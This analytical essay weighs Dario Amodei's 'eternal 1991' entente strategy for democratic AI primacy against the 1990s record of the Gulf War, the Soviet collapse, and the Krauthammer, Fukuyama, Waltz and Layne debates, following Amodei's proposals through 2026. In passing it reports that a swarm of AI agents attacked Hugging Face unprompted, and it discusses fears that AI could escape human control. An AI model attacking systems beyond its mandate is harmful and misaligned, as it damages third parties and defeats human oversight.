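# "Eternal 1991": AI superiority as a way to lasting democratic primacy, judged against the record of the 1990s

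## What happened in 1991 and why an essay on AI invokes it

The phrase "eternal 1991" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay on the good that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Amodei heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He used the phrase for a future in which democracies turn a lead in AI into a lasting upper hand over autocracies and liberal democracy prevails.

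In early 1991, a coalition under American command won a short war in the Persian Gulf with very few losses. At the end of the year, the Soviet Union, the other superpower of the Cold War, dissolved. The two events had separate causes, but together they left the United States without a military equal.

### The Gulf War

Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, invaded its small, oil-rich neighbour Kuwait in August 1990. The United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia and gathered a coalition of more than thirty countries, including Britain, France and Egypt. The United Nations Security Council authorised the use of force, and the Soviet Union voted in favour.

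The fullest public audit of the fighting is *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for the US Congress. It describes the war as mainly a 43-day air campaign, from 17 January to 28 February 1991, with the main ground campaign taking up only the last 100 hours. By the end, the United States had about 1,600 combat aircraft in the region. They flew some 40,000 missions against ground targets and 50,000 in support. Their average daily bomb tonnage was 85 per cent of the American daily average against Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

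Many people had expected heavy casualties, but the air war "reversed" that expectation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert Storm*. About 150 Americans died in battle. Nobody made a reliable count of the Iraqi dead. An early American intelligence estimate was 100,000, and most later estimates are far lower.

Laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft came to stand for the victory. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircrew holds on the target. The stealth aircraft used in this war, the F-117, has a shape and coating that return very little of a radar signal, so air defences struggle to find it. Television showed cockpit film of single bombs flying into single buildings, and many viewers assumed the whole war was fought that way.

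Manufacturers and the Defense Department had spoken of one bomb for one target, but GAO found that aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each target that analysts judged destroyed. Guided weapons made up 8 per cent of the tonnage that aircraft delivered and 84 per cent of the cost of munitions. A fuller version of the audit, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), put the F-117's hit rate at between 41 and 60 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent the Air Force had reported. Cloud, smoke and humidity degraded the sensors. Gaps in intelligence also limited the campaign. Wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed, but UN inspectors later learned that the list of 21 was incomplete.

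Defenders of the new weapons disputed the audit. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, told Congress's auditors that the most complex weapons had faced the toughest defences and so could not be compared with older ones, The Spokesman-Review reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that the auditors had planted the impression that stealth and precision brought no advantage. The audit did not go that far. GAO called the war perhaps the most successful the United States fought in the twentieth century, and allowed that the combat performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented".

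The coalition had real military superiority, but it fought under favorable conditions. It gained control of the air almost immediately, Iraq's response was limited, and the desert terrain suited air attack. Other armed forces, especially China's, studied the campaign to learn what they would one day have to match.

### The end of the Soviet Union

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials put their president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest at his holiday house in Crimea, and announced the next day that they had taken power. They wanted to stop his reforms and hold the Union together. Crowds in Moscow rallied to Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, and the coup collapsed within three days. The failed coup finished off the Union. The Communist Party lost its hold on the state, one republic after another declared independence, and on 8 December the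 leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Union. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December. A few months later Reason's *New World Man* (1992) dated the psychological beginning of the twenty-first century to the failed coup.

No foreign army took part in the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev had been winding down the Cold War for years, and the communist governments of Central Europe had already fallen in 1989. Historians still argue over how much American military pressure and the cost of the arms race hastened the end. The question matters to anyone who takes 1991 as a model, because the Soviet Union fell largely from internal causes, and a strategy that uses superior force to make a rival accept terms would have to achieve the same result from outside.

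### A claim about power

Scholars of international relations call the arrangement that followed *unipolarity*, a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), by the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer, attached the word to the period. Krauthammer adapted the essay for *Foreign Affairs* from a lecture of September 1990, so he was writing before the fighting in the Gulf began and more than a year before the Soviet Union ended. He argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict, wherever in the world it chose to act. He rejected the conventional forecast of a world of several powers, which would have included Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China, and a diminished Soviet Union.

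Krauthammer's main evidence was the crisis over Kuwait. Germany and Japan were economic giants, but they stayed in the background once the fighting started, and he concluded that wealth does not turn into influence by itself. He also scorned the coalition as "pseudo-multilateralism", in which a dominant power acts essentially alone and recruits partners for the sake of appearances.

He then took up the obvious objection that the United States could not afford its foreign commitments. American ministers had toured the world asking allies to help pay for the Gulf deployment, and some historians warned of "imperial overstretch", the tendency of great powers to exhaust themselves through such commitments. Krauthammer answered with figures for output and defence spending, shown in the first two rows of the table.

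| The American position around 1990–91 | Figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output (gross national product) | 22–26% | Much the same through the twentieth century, except just after the Second World War |
| Defence spending as a share of US output | 5.4% | Almost twice as much under President Kennedy; 4% planned for 1995 |
| Allies in NATO, the Atlantic alliance | 15 | The Soviet Union's own alliance, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in July 1991 |

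The United States also had defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others, and after the Soviet Union dissolved, no other country's military budget came close to the American one. But the American share of world output had not risen, as the first row of the table shows. The United States became the only superpower because the other one collapsed, and it held that position with about a quarter of the world's economy.

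Many Americans did not feel dominant at the time. Fareed Zakaria recalled in *Foreign Affairs* that Paul Tsongas, a presidential candidate in 1992, kept telling audiences that the Cold War was over and that Japan and Germany had won it. According to an essay in VQR, the full extent of American primacy came with the Soviet collapse, an economic decline in Japan and Germany that few had foreseen, and the American boom of the 1990s. "1991" is therefore partly shorthand for a position that took most of a decade to become clear.

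Theorists were puzzled that states seemed to have stopped *balancing*, or trying to offset the power of a stronger state. States have usually resisted any power that grew much stronger than the rest, either by building up their own arms (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). The National Interest's *American Ascendancy* says such efforts had been central to relations between the great powers since before 1500. Krauthammer argued that after two world wars and the Cold War, the industrial countries of the North no longer had an ideology to fight over, and they sought security by lining up behind the United States. His argument about power therefore depended on a premise about ideas, to which he gave only a sentence or two.

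Krauthammer expected danger from small, aggressive "Weapon States", with Iraq as the first example and North Korea as a likely second, that would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological arms and the missiles to deliver them. He wanted the United States to deny them technology, disarm those that got the weapons anyway, and build defences against the rest. He thought nobody else could do it and that the alternative to unipolarity was chaos. If American primacy ended early, he expected the reasons to be domestic: low savings, poor schools, rising welfare spending, and a public that might prefer to stay at home. He wanted American power to provide order, and the spread of democracy has almost no place in his essay.

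### A claim about ideas

The other famous thesis of those years came from Francis Fukuyama, an American political analyst who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and in the State Department. His essay "The End of History?" appeared in the summer of 1989, before the Berlin Wall came down, and he expanded it into a book three years later. The essay is about *liberal democracy*, a system in which citizens choose their government in competitive elections and the law guarantees everyone basic rights that the government must respect.

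The title of Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) has misled people ever since. He used "History", with a capital letter, in a sense he took from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, to mean a single process in which human societies move from one form of government to the next because each form has defects that eventually bring it down. The process could end with a form that had no fundamental contradictions. Marx had thought this would be communism, but Fukuyama argued that it was liberal democracy. Fukuyama still expected wars, coups and massacres to continue, some countries never to achieve stable democracy, and others to lapse into theocracy or military rule. He denied only that anyone would come up with a better principle. In his view, none of liberal democracy's past rivals, which included monarchy, fascism and communism, still had a claim to be valid for all mankind.

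This was a claim about legitimacy. In *Have we reached the end of history?*, a RAND version of the essay, Fukuyama (1989) argued that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas. Its victory in the material world was still incomplete, but he expected the ideal to prevail there in the long run.

The book gives two reasons for that expectation. One is modern science. Technology brings decisive military advantages, so any state that values its independence must modernise to defend itself, and modernisation pushes societies towards cities, mass education and, in the end, capitalism. But Fukuyama found no economic necessity that would make an advanced industrial country democratic, and he listed counter-examples including Bismarck's Germany and Singapore. He also granted that authoritarian states can often grow faster than democracies.

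Fukuyama's second reason, again taken from Hegel, was that people want others to recognise their worth, as well as wanting goods and safety. An aristocracy or a dictatorship grants recognition to a few, while a democracy grants it to every citizen through equal rights. He argued that people start to demand this as they become richer and better educated, and that prosperous dictatorships such as Franco's Spain therefore could not satisfy their subjects for good. The first reason is not enough on its own, so the whole forecast depends on this one, which is much harder to test than the argument about technology. Nationalists and religious believers also want recognition, for their own group or their own god. Fukuyama treated these as less rational forms of the same desire, but he did not show that the rational form must win.

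Ayşe Zarakol, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, objected in The Ideas Letter's *Certainty and Strange Thoughts* that, by Fukuyama's own account, the West had entered the twentieth century with the same confidence in liberal democracy. That confidence had been wrong, and he never explained why it should be right the second time. She still credits him with seeing that liberalism was the last of the century's ideologies left standing.

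Readers soon took the thesis for a celebration of the West, or simply of the United States. The philosopher Joseph McCarney, in *Shaping Ends*, called this reading "wholly misconceived" in 1993, but it persisted. The Lowy Institute's *The End of History, a generation on* (2017) explains that if liberal democracy had won, its most powerful representative had presumably won too, and that by the mid-1990s "the end of history" stood for a world in which no one could challenge the United States in arms, wealth, technology or even culture. It adds that the stress on ideology drew attention away from the two things that would do most to shape the following decades, the shift of economic weight towards China and the survival of old-fashioned nationalism.

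### How the two claims come apart

Amodei combines the two ideas again, describing an eternal 1991 as a world where democracies have the upper hand "and Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The upper hand is the kind of power Krauthammer described, except that a group of countries holds it instead of one. Fukuyama's dreams concern what people everywhere regard as legitimate government. Both seemed to be coming true in 1991, but that alone doesn't show that the first caused the second.

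The events of the time only weakly support that. The dictatorships whose failure impressed Fukuyama had been falling for two decades, in Latin America and southern Europe as well as in the communist bloc, and for most of that period the Soviet Union still matched the United States militarily. Much of the democratic advance therefore came before unipolarity and cannot have resulted from it. American use of superior force did not always serve democracy either. The 1991 coalition restored Kuwait's hereditary emir to power, and one of its main members was Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The Chinese government, which had sent troops against the Tiananmen Square protesters in 1989, remained in power through 1991.

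Either claim could therefore fail while the other held. The United States and its allies might keep a large military lead while their own citizens lost faith in elections and dictatorships survived elsewhere. Or liberal democracy might spread while power dispersed among a dozen democracies, which would end unipolarity without contradicting Fukuyama.

The word "eternal" is also a problem. Krauthammer called unipolarity a moment, and expected powers equal to the United States to emerge in perhaps another generation. Fukuyama argued that a principle of government would last, but he did not claim that the lead of any state practising it would. His account of technology suggests that such a lead would not last, because every state that wants to remain independent has a strong reason to acquire a new technology that confers a decisive military advantage.

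## The proposal for a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI

A government that sees a decisive technology coming will try to acquire it, and *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes to deal with this in two stages. A coalition of democracies first withholds the computer chips that rivals need for advanced AI. Once ahead, it offers them a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Amodei calls this the *entente strategy*, after the title of a then-forthcoming RAND paper, and describes it as his current guess at the best approach. It takes up only a few paragraphs of a long essay, under the heading "Peace and governance".

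### What the plan assumes

The plan concerns what Amodei calls *powerful AI*, which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and controlling robots, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it can also run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a later essay on the dangers of AI.

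In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He asked what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He did not expect the world to change overnight, because experiments take time and people resist change. He thought AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine.

The earlier parts of the essay describe what the coalition could offer, and new medicine is the most certain part. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is less sure about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way and some people may refuse effective treatments. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he does not promise that AI will close the gap.

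He is gloomier about politics, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He sees only a "very loose trend" from technology and wealth towards democracy and peace, with frequent setbacks. He says that the final triumph Fukuyama wrote about "hasn't happened yet", and that American policymakers were wrong to believe free trade would liberalise China. He finds no strong reason to think AI will structurally favour democracy, and says it might even help dictators by improving propaganda and surveillance.

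The case for the plan depends on this pessimism. Amodei wants democracies to have the advantage when AI arrives because he thinks it will serve whoever controls it. If AI inherently favoured democracy, it would matter less who built it first.

### From chips to a bargain

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the chip supply chain, building up its own AI quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run large AI models. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan and countries allied to the United States, make the best chips and the machines that produce them.

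In Amodei's proposal, the coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he names some possible routes to military domination (weapons, cyber operations, influence operations and manufacturing), but he does not explain how a lead in AI becomes military superiority. This omission matters because smart bombs alone did not win the Gulf War.

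The coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this with Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A general-purpose AI would be at least as hard to confine to peaceful uses as a reactor, so the coalition might have to share finished medicines and services and keep the models to itself.

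The other difficulty is what countries must do in return. Atoms for Peace restricted what they did with the technology, while Amodei asks them to support a political programme. He does not say whether they must become democracies themselves. If support is enough, a friendly dictatorship qualifies, as Saudi Arabia did for the coalition of 1991. A stricter rule would do more for democracy, but fewer governments would join.

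Under Amodei's proposal, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated as more countries accept its offer. Eventually they are better off accepting it too, giving up competition with democracies in order to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. The bargain does not require a rival to hold elections, so a dictatorship could accept it and go on jailing its critics. That would defeat one of Amodei's reasons for wanting democracies to set the terms for powerful AI, which is to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

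If the proposal works, Amodei writes, democracies will be strong enough to avoid being conquered or sabotaged, and "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". That could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991". He adds that this will be very difficult and will require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments.

### Democracy within countries

Amodei treats the contest between democracy and autocracy inside each country as a separate problem. He has "some optimism" about it, provided that democracies already control the most powerful AI. Democratic governments could then counter autocratic propaganda and open channels of information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block.

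Amodei gives two reasons why this might tilt the world towards democracy. One is that health, education and well-being tend to go with lower support for authoritarian leaders, so a richer and healthier world should be more democratic, other things being equal. The other is that repressive governments depend on keeping people isolated from one another. Many citizens may despise a ruler but stay quiet because they don't know how many others agree and fear being alone. Once their opposition becomes common knowledge, the ruler is in danger. Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, developed techniques for creating such moments, and Amodei imagines an AI with superhuman skill at this "in everyone's pocket".

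This part of the plan works against the bargain, because the coalition would offer an autocrat benefits and security to stop competing while giving his subjects a tool for overthrowing him that he cannot block. The more effective he expects that tool to be, the less the bargain is worth to him. The coalition could promise to withhold the tool, but it would then give up its best means of spreading democracy. Amodei does not say which he would choose.

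He also hopes that AI could improve existing democracies by making courts more impartial, helping public services give people what the law entitles them to, and helping citizens find common ground. He concedes that these ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

### The six conditions

The many hedges make the forecast modest but also hard to refute, because almost any outcome is compatible with a claim about what could optimistically happen. The plan's requirements are easier to test. Amodei does not list them, but six follow from his text.

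1. A lead in AI yields superiority. The coalition must be able to turn better AI into military and economic strength that rivals cannot offset by other means.
2. The rewards win over third countries. Enough governments must want what the coalition offers, and accept its political terms, to leave the adversaries isolated.
3. Rivals accept the bargain. They must prefer giving up the competition to arming, stealing the technology, waiting or attacking.
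4. Democracy gains ground within countries. Prosperity and free information must weaken authoritarian governments at home.
5. The leading states stay democratic and judge well. Amodei asks for "extraordinarily wise decisions" about carrot and stick, and the plan has no purpose if the states with the upper hand cease to be democracies.
6. The lead lasts. A temporary advantage must become durable.

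All six have to hold for the full result. If each had a four-in-five chance and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about one in four (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). This is only an illustration, because they are not independent. For example, overwhelming superiority would make rivals more likely to accept the bargain, but it would also tempt the leading states more.

The third and sixth conditions together explain how an advantage that is "even just temporary" could lead to an "eternal 1991". If rivals give up the race while the coalition is ahead, it does not have to keep outpacing them. Otherwise, it has to stay ahead of determined competitors indefinitely, unless self-improving AI gives it a lead they cannot close.

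### How the argument changed after 2024

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Many observers concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed, but Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In an interview with Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, he explained that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to make models at or near the frontier.

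ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes Amodei's post on the subject at length. Amodei expected a bipolar world, with powerful AI on both sides, if China could get millions of chips, and a unipolar one, "at least temporarily", if it could not. He thought China might take the lead in the bipolar world because it could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base. That possibility strengthens the case for a coalition lead but weakens the first condition. If China would win with equal AI, then factories and political will matter a great deal, and the coalition's lead in AI must be large enough to offset China's advantage in them.

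At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said the next summit should treat keeping democracies in the lead in AI as one of its central issues. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He spoke of "America's lead" and of putting America's national security first, which suited his audience but left out the coalition. He also said Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

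In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. If he were advising a head of state, he would worry that these geniuses had hostile aims of their own, and that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might use them to take over the world. The 2024 plan had said democracies should seek a dominant position in AI. The new essay also treated that position as a danger whoever held it, including a company. Amodei had changed his mind about speed as well. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

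Anthropic later published two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028. It reasoned that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for its use, so responsibility should rest with elected governments. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the essay presented AI as a strategic weapon of states and called for both compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and an agency with the power to block dangerous ones. Amodei had not asked for such an agency when he set out the entente strategy.

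The largest change came in September 2026, with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded Amodei that companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
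- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei continued to support denying China access to chips. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States and its allies to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote use of data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He believed these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He also still hoped for a "renaissance of democracy and freedom", though none of the three measures is a way to bring it about.

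In 2024 he had proposed that the coalition scale quickly and turn its advantage into superiority, but by 2026 he saw the lead as time that democracies could spend on safety. He warned that Chinese projects could pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than the lead. Democracies can't use the time they spend on safety to build a military advantage as well.

The democracies' lead may be small. Amodei estimates that the best American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead and over a tenth of a twelve-month one. He also asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days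 before a new frontier model may work on its successors. This would shorten the lead by less than the full wait, since other research could continue, but a rival under no such rule would still gain ground. Anthropic's self-imposed wait is only 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

Part 2 again rejects a halt to AI development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei says.

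### The dialogue with China

Under the 2024 plan, authoritarian governments would either accept the coalition's bargain or face isolation. The September 2026 essay treats them as possible partners in limited agreements, because neither side can contain some of the dangers alone. According to Kumari, the options Amodei describes range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through joint testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad agreement to limit the overall rate of AI development would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Any deal therefore needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that the other side could not gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

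Neither government responded by slowing down. President Trump said the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as a coordinated play "to blunt China's AI advance". China Daily still endorsed cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone and welcomed a planned dialogue on AI safety.

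On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in the United States, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. In a footnote to Part 2, Amodei applauds the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, and also urges the United States not to loosen export controls.

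An incident channel does not restrict what either country does. It lies at the cautious end of Amodei's range, and neither side loses much if the other breaks it, which probably explains why the two governments could agree on it. It also has little to do with the bargain proposed in 2024, since China has not offered to stop competing and the United States has not offered it the benefits of powerful AI in return.

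### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the coalition might not be able to control what it builds. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, raised this objection within days of the 2024 essay. He argued that a race to build uncontrollable systems has no winner, because whichever side finishes first loses control. He wanted governments to restrict such systems at home and pursue narrower AI tools that people can control.

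Amodei replies that the outcome depends on how carefully developers work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, but rejects the claim that first principles show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. Part 2 adds a promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes it can nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The attack on Hugging Face supports Tegmark's view, as Amodei partly concedes when he reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and other companies. If Tegmark is right, none of the six conditions matters, because they all assume that the AI does what the coalition wants.

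Another objection is that even if governments control their AI, the coalition's lead could provoke its rival. Scholars call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another state less safe, the other responds, and both end up in more danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a report by FP Analytics which warned that Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, an attack there would also disrupt the coalition's supply.

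Amodei answers that a Chinese lead would be worse. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. A government that represses its own people does not necessarily intend to conquer others, so Amodei needs evidence about China's aims abroad as well as its conduct at home. He can fairly answer that intentions change and that nobody should want to depend on them. Even so, the security dilemma is most dangerous for the boldest version of his plan, because a rival can tolerate a lead it expects to close in a year but has a reason to act early against one that its owner hopes to make eternal. This bears directly on the third condition.

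Bauschard also asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model while another uses AI in more factories and vehicles, and drones still need minerals, engineers, energy and supply lines. The figures that Kumari takes from Fortune show strengths on both sides. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, by a White House count, and its models remain months ahead. But some Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost, and open Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the previous year.

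Those downloads also make the second condition harder to meet, because the carrot works best if the coalition is the only supplier. A government that can download a fairly good Chinese model for free has less reason to join a programme to promote democracy. The coalition would have to offer something the free models cannot, such as cures that only the most capable systems can find.

Some critics doubt that a coalition of democracies is the right body to manage AI risks. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' political alignment. Managing such risks requires inspections where they arise and rules that the people bound by them have helped to write. A coalition that leaves out much of the world will struggle to achieve either. Amodei's third step partly addresses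 this problem, though it gives countries outside the two leading powers no obvious say.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He was attacking the proposed legislation, but the complaint applies more strongly to the 2024 plan, which gives democracies military superiority and relies on them to use it wisely.

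Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it does not make the argument wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei proposes to pace the industry while running the company that currently leads it, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls on China also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But the company has turned away Chinese-owned customers and postponed its own next model, both at some cost. The delay may not have cost it much, since its shares rose by about 8 per cent on the news, according to Parekh.

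The best argument for the strategy is that someone will build powerful AI, and the alternatives to a democratic lead are worse than the critics admit. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If AI makes surveillance and propaganda much more effective, a world in which dictatorships have it first, or have it on equal terms, could be very hard to reverse, and democracies that held back would have given up their chance to prevent it. This is a strong argument for staying ahead, even if the lead lasted only a few years and won over no rivals. But an eternal 1991 also requires rivals to accept the bargain and their citizens to become freer, and the argument does not show that either would happen.

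## What scholars of the 1990s predicted about American primacy

The central question about unipolarity in the 1990s was how other states would react to a much stronger one. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne expected new great powers to rise and offset American strength. William Wohlforth thought no state would try, because the gap was too wide. G. John Ikenberry thought the reaction would depend on whether the United States accepted limits on its own power.

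### The forecast of new great powers

Waltz and Layne were *structural realists*, who explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide for its own security and watch the strength of the others.

In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Layne described how unipolarity would end. Economies grow at different speeds, so some countries catch up with the leader. As they get richer, they acquire trade and investments abroad that they want to protect, and they can afford the forces to do it. The leader's strength also gives them a motive to arm, because even if its present government is friendly, a later one may not be, and a country that trusted in good intentions could find itself defenceless. Rising states therefore copy the leader's weapons and methods of administration until there are several great powers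 again, an arrangement called *multipolarity*.

Layne found two earlier cases. In 1660 France was the only great power in Europe. England and Austria fought it in two long wars and copied how it raised taxes and ran its army, and by 1713 England, Austria and Russia were all great powers. Britain held a similar position in 1860, with a navy as strong as the next three or four combined. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 per cent in 1880 to 13.6 per cent in 1913, when Germany's share was 14.8 per cent and that of the United States was 32 per cent. Layne concluded that American unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010, with Germany and Japan the most likely new powers.

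The precedents support Layne's prediction less well than he thought. Germany built its fleet against Britain, but Layne admitted that it was unclear whether the United States was also reacting to British dominance, from which it gained a good deal. Uneven growth cannot explain Japan's rise, because its share of world manufacturing barely grew between 1860 and 1938. By Layne's own count, the earlier periods of unipolarity lasted up to fifty years. If they were typical, the American one could have lasted until about 2040, so they gave him little reason to expect it to end so soon.

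In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) thought that Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state might become great powers within ten to twenty years, though the United States would keep its economic and military lead for some time.

Seven years later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz still called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power, but he no longer gave a date, saying that theory could show that a new balance would form but not when. That made his forecast almost impossible to refute. He argued that balancing had been so slow because the end of the Cold War left only one great power, whereas earlier great wars had left several that could quickly form a new balance.

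Waltz also expected the United States to suffer from imperial overstretch. He argued that a country's foreign policy becomes capricious without a serious enemy to discipline it. His example was Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to the war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

Some of his predictions in 2000 were specific enough to test. He expected the shift of power to come in Asia, where China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competently governed. He was right, and China's economy grew faster over the next decade than the 7 to 9 per cent a year he thought it could sustain. He also expected Japan to lose its inhibitions about nuclear weapons as memories of the Second World War faded, but Japan has not built any.

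In 2006, with four years of his forecast period still to run, Layne conceded that he and Waltz had been wrong. He gave three reasons:

- The second-rank powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as reasons to balance against it.
- Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that held them back.
- It is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than to stop one that is still rising.

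He still accepted the reasoning behind the forecast and thought China might yet fulfil it. In a later interview with E-International Relations, he complained that "unipolar moment" euphoria had pushed great-power politics aside until China's rise brought it back. That rise bears out Waltz's forecast for one of his three candidates, though it took longer than either man had expected. Their theory is therefore useful today for predicting what rivals will want to do, but not how soon they can do it.

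### The 1992 plan to prevent rivals

Some American officials also expected new great powers to emerge if nobody acted, and wanted to prevent it. The Pentagon's Defense Planning Guidance is a classified document that sets out what the armed services should prepare for when they draw up their budgets. In March 1992 *The New York Times* reported on a leaked draft of a new edition under the headline "U.S. Strategy Plan Calls for Insuring No Rivals Develop".

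The drafters wanted the United States to take enough account of the interests of the advanced industrial countries to discourage them from challenging its leadership. They also wanted it to keep the means to deter possible competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role. The obvious countries in question were Germany and Japan, both American allies, and the plan was mostly to reassure them. If the United States went on protecting them and kept world trade open, they would have little reason to build the forces of a great power.

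The draft caused a public row, and the Pentagon removed the passages about remaining the only superpower from later versions. Layne believed that the leaked text still reflected official thinking. He pointed to a 1991 Pentagon study in which the main risk to American security was that Germany or Japan would leave the American-led system and act independently. In his later article, Layne argued that the Clinton administration toned down the language but kept the strategy. In 2002, the George W. Bush administration said openly that no other country should hope to surpass or equal American power.

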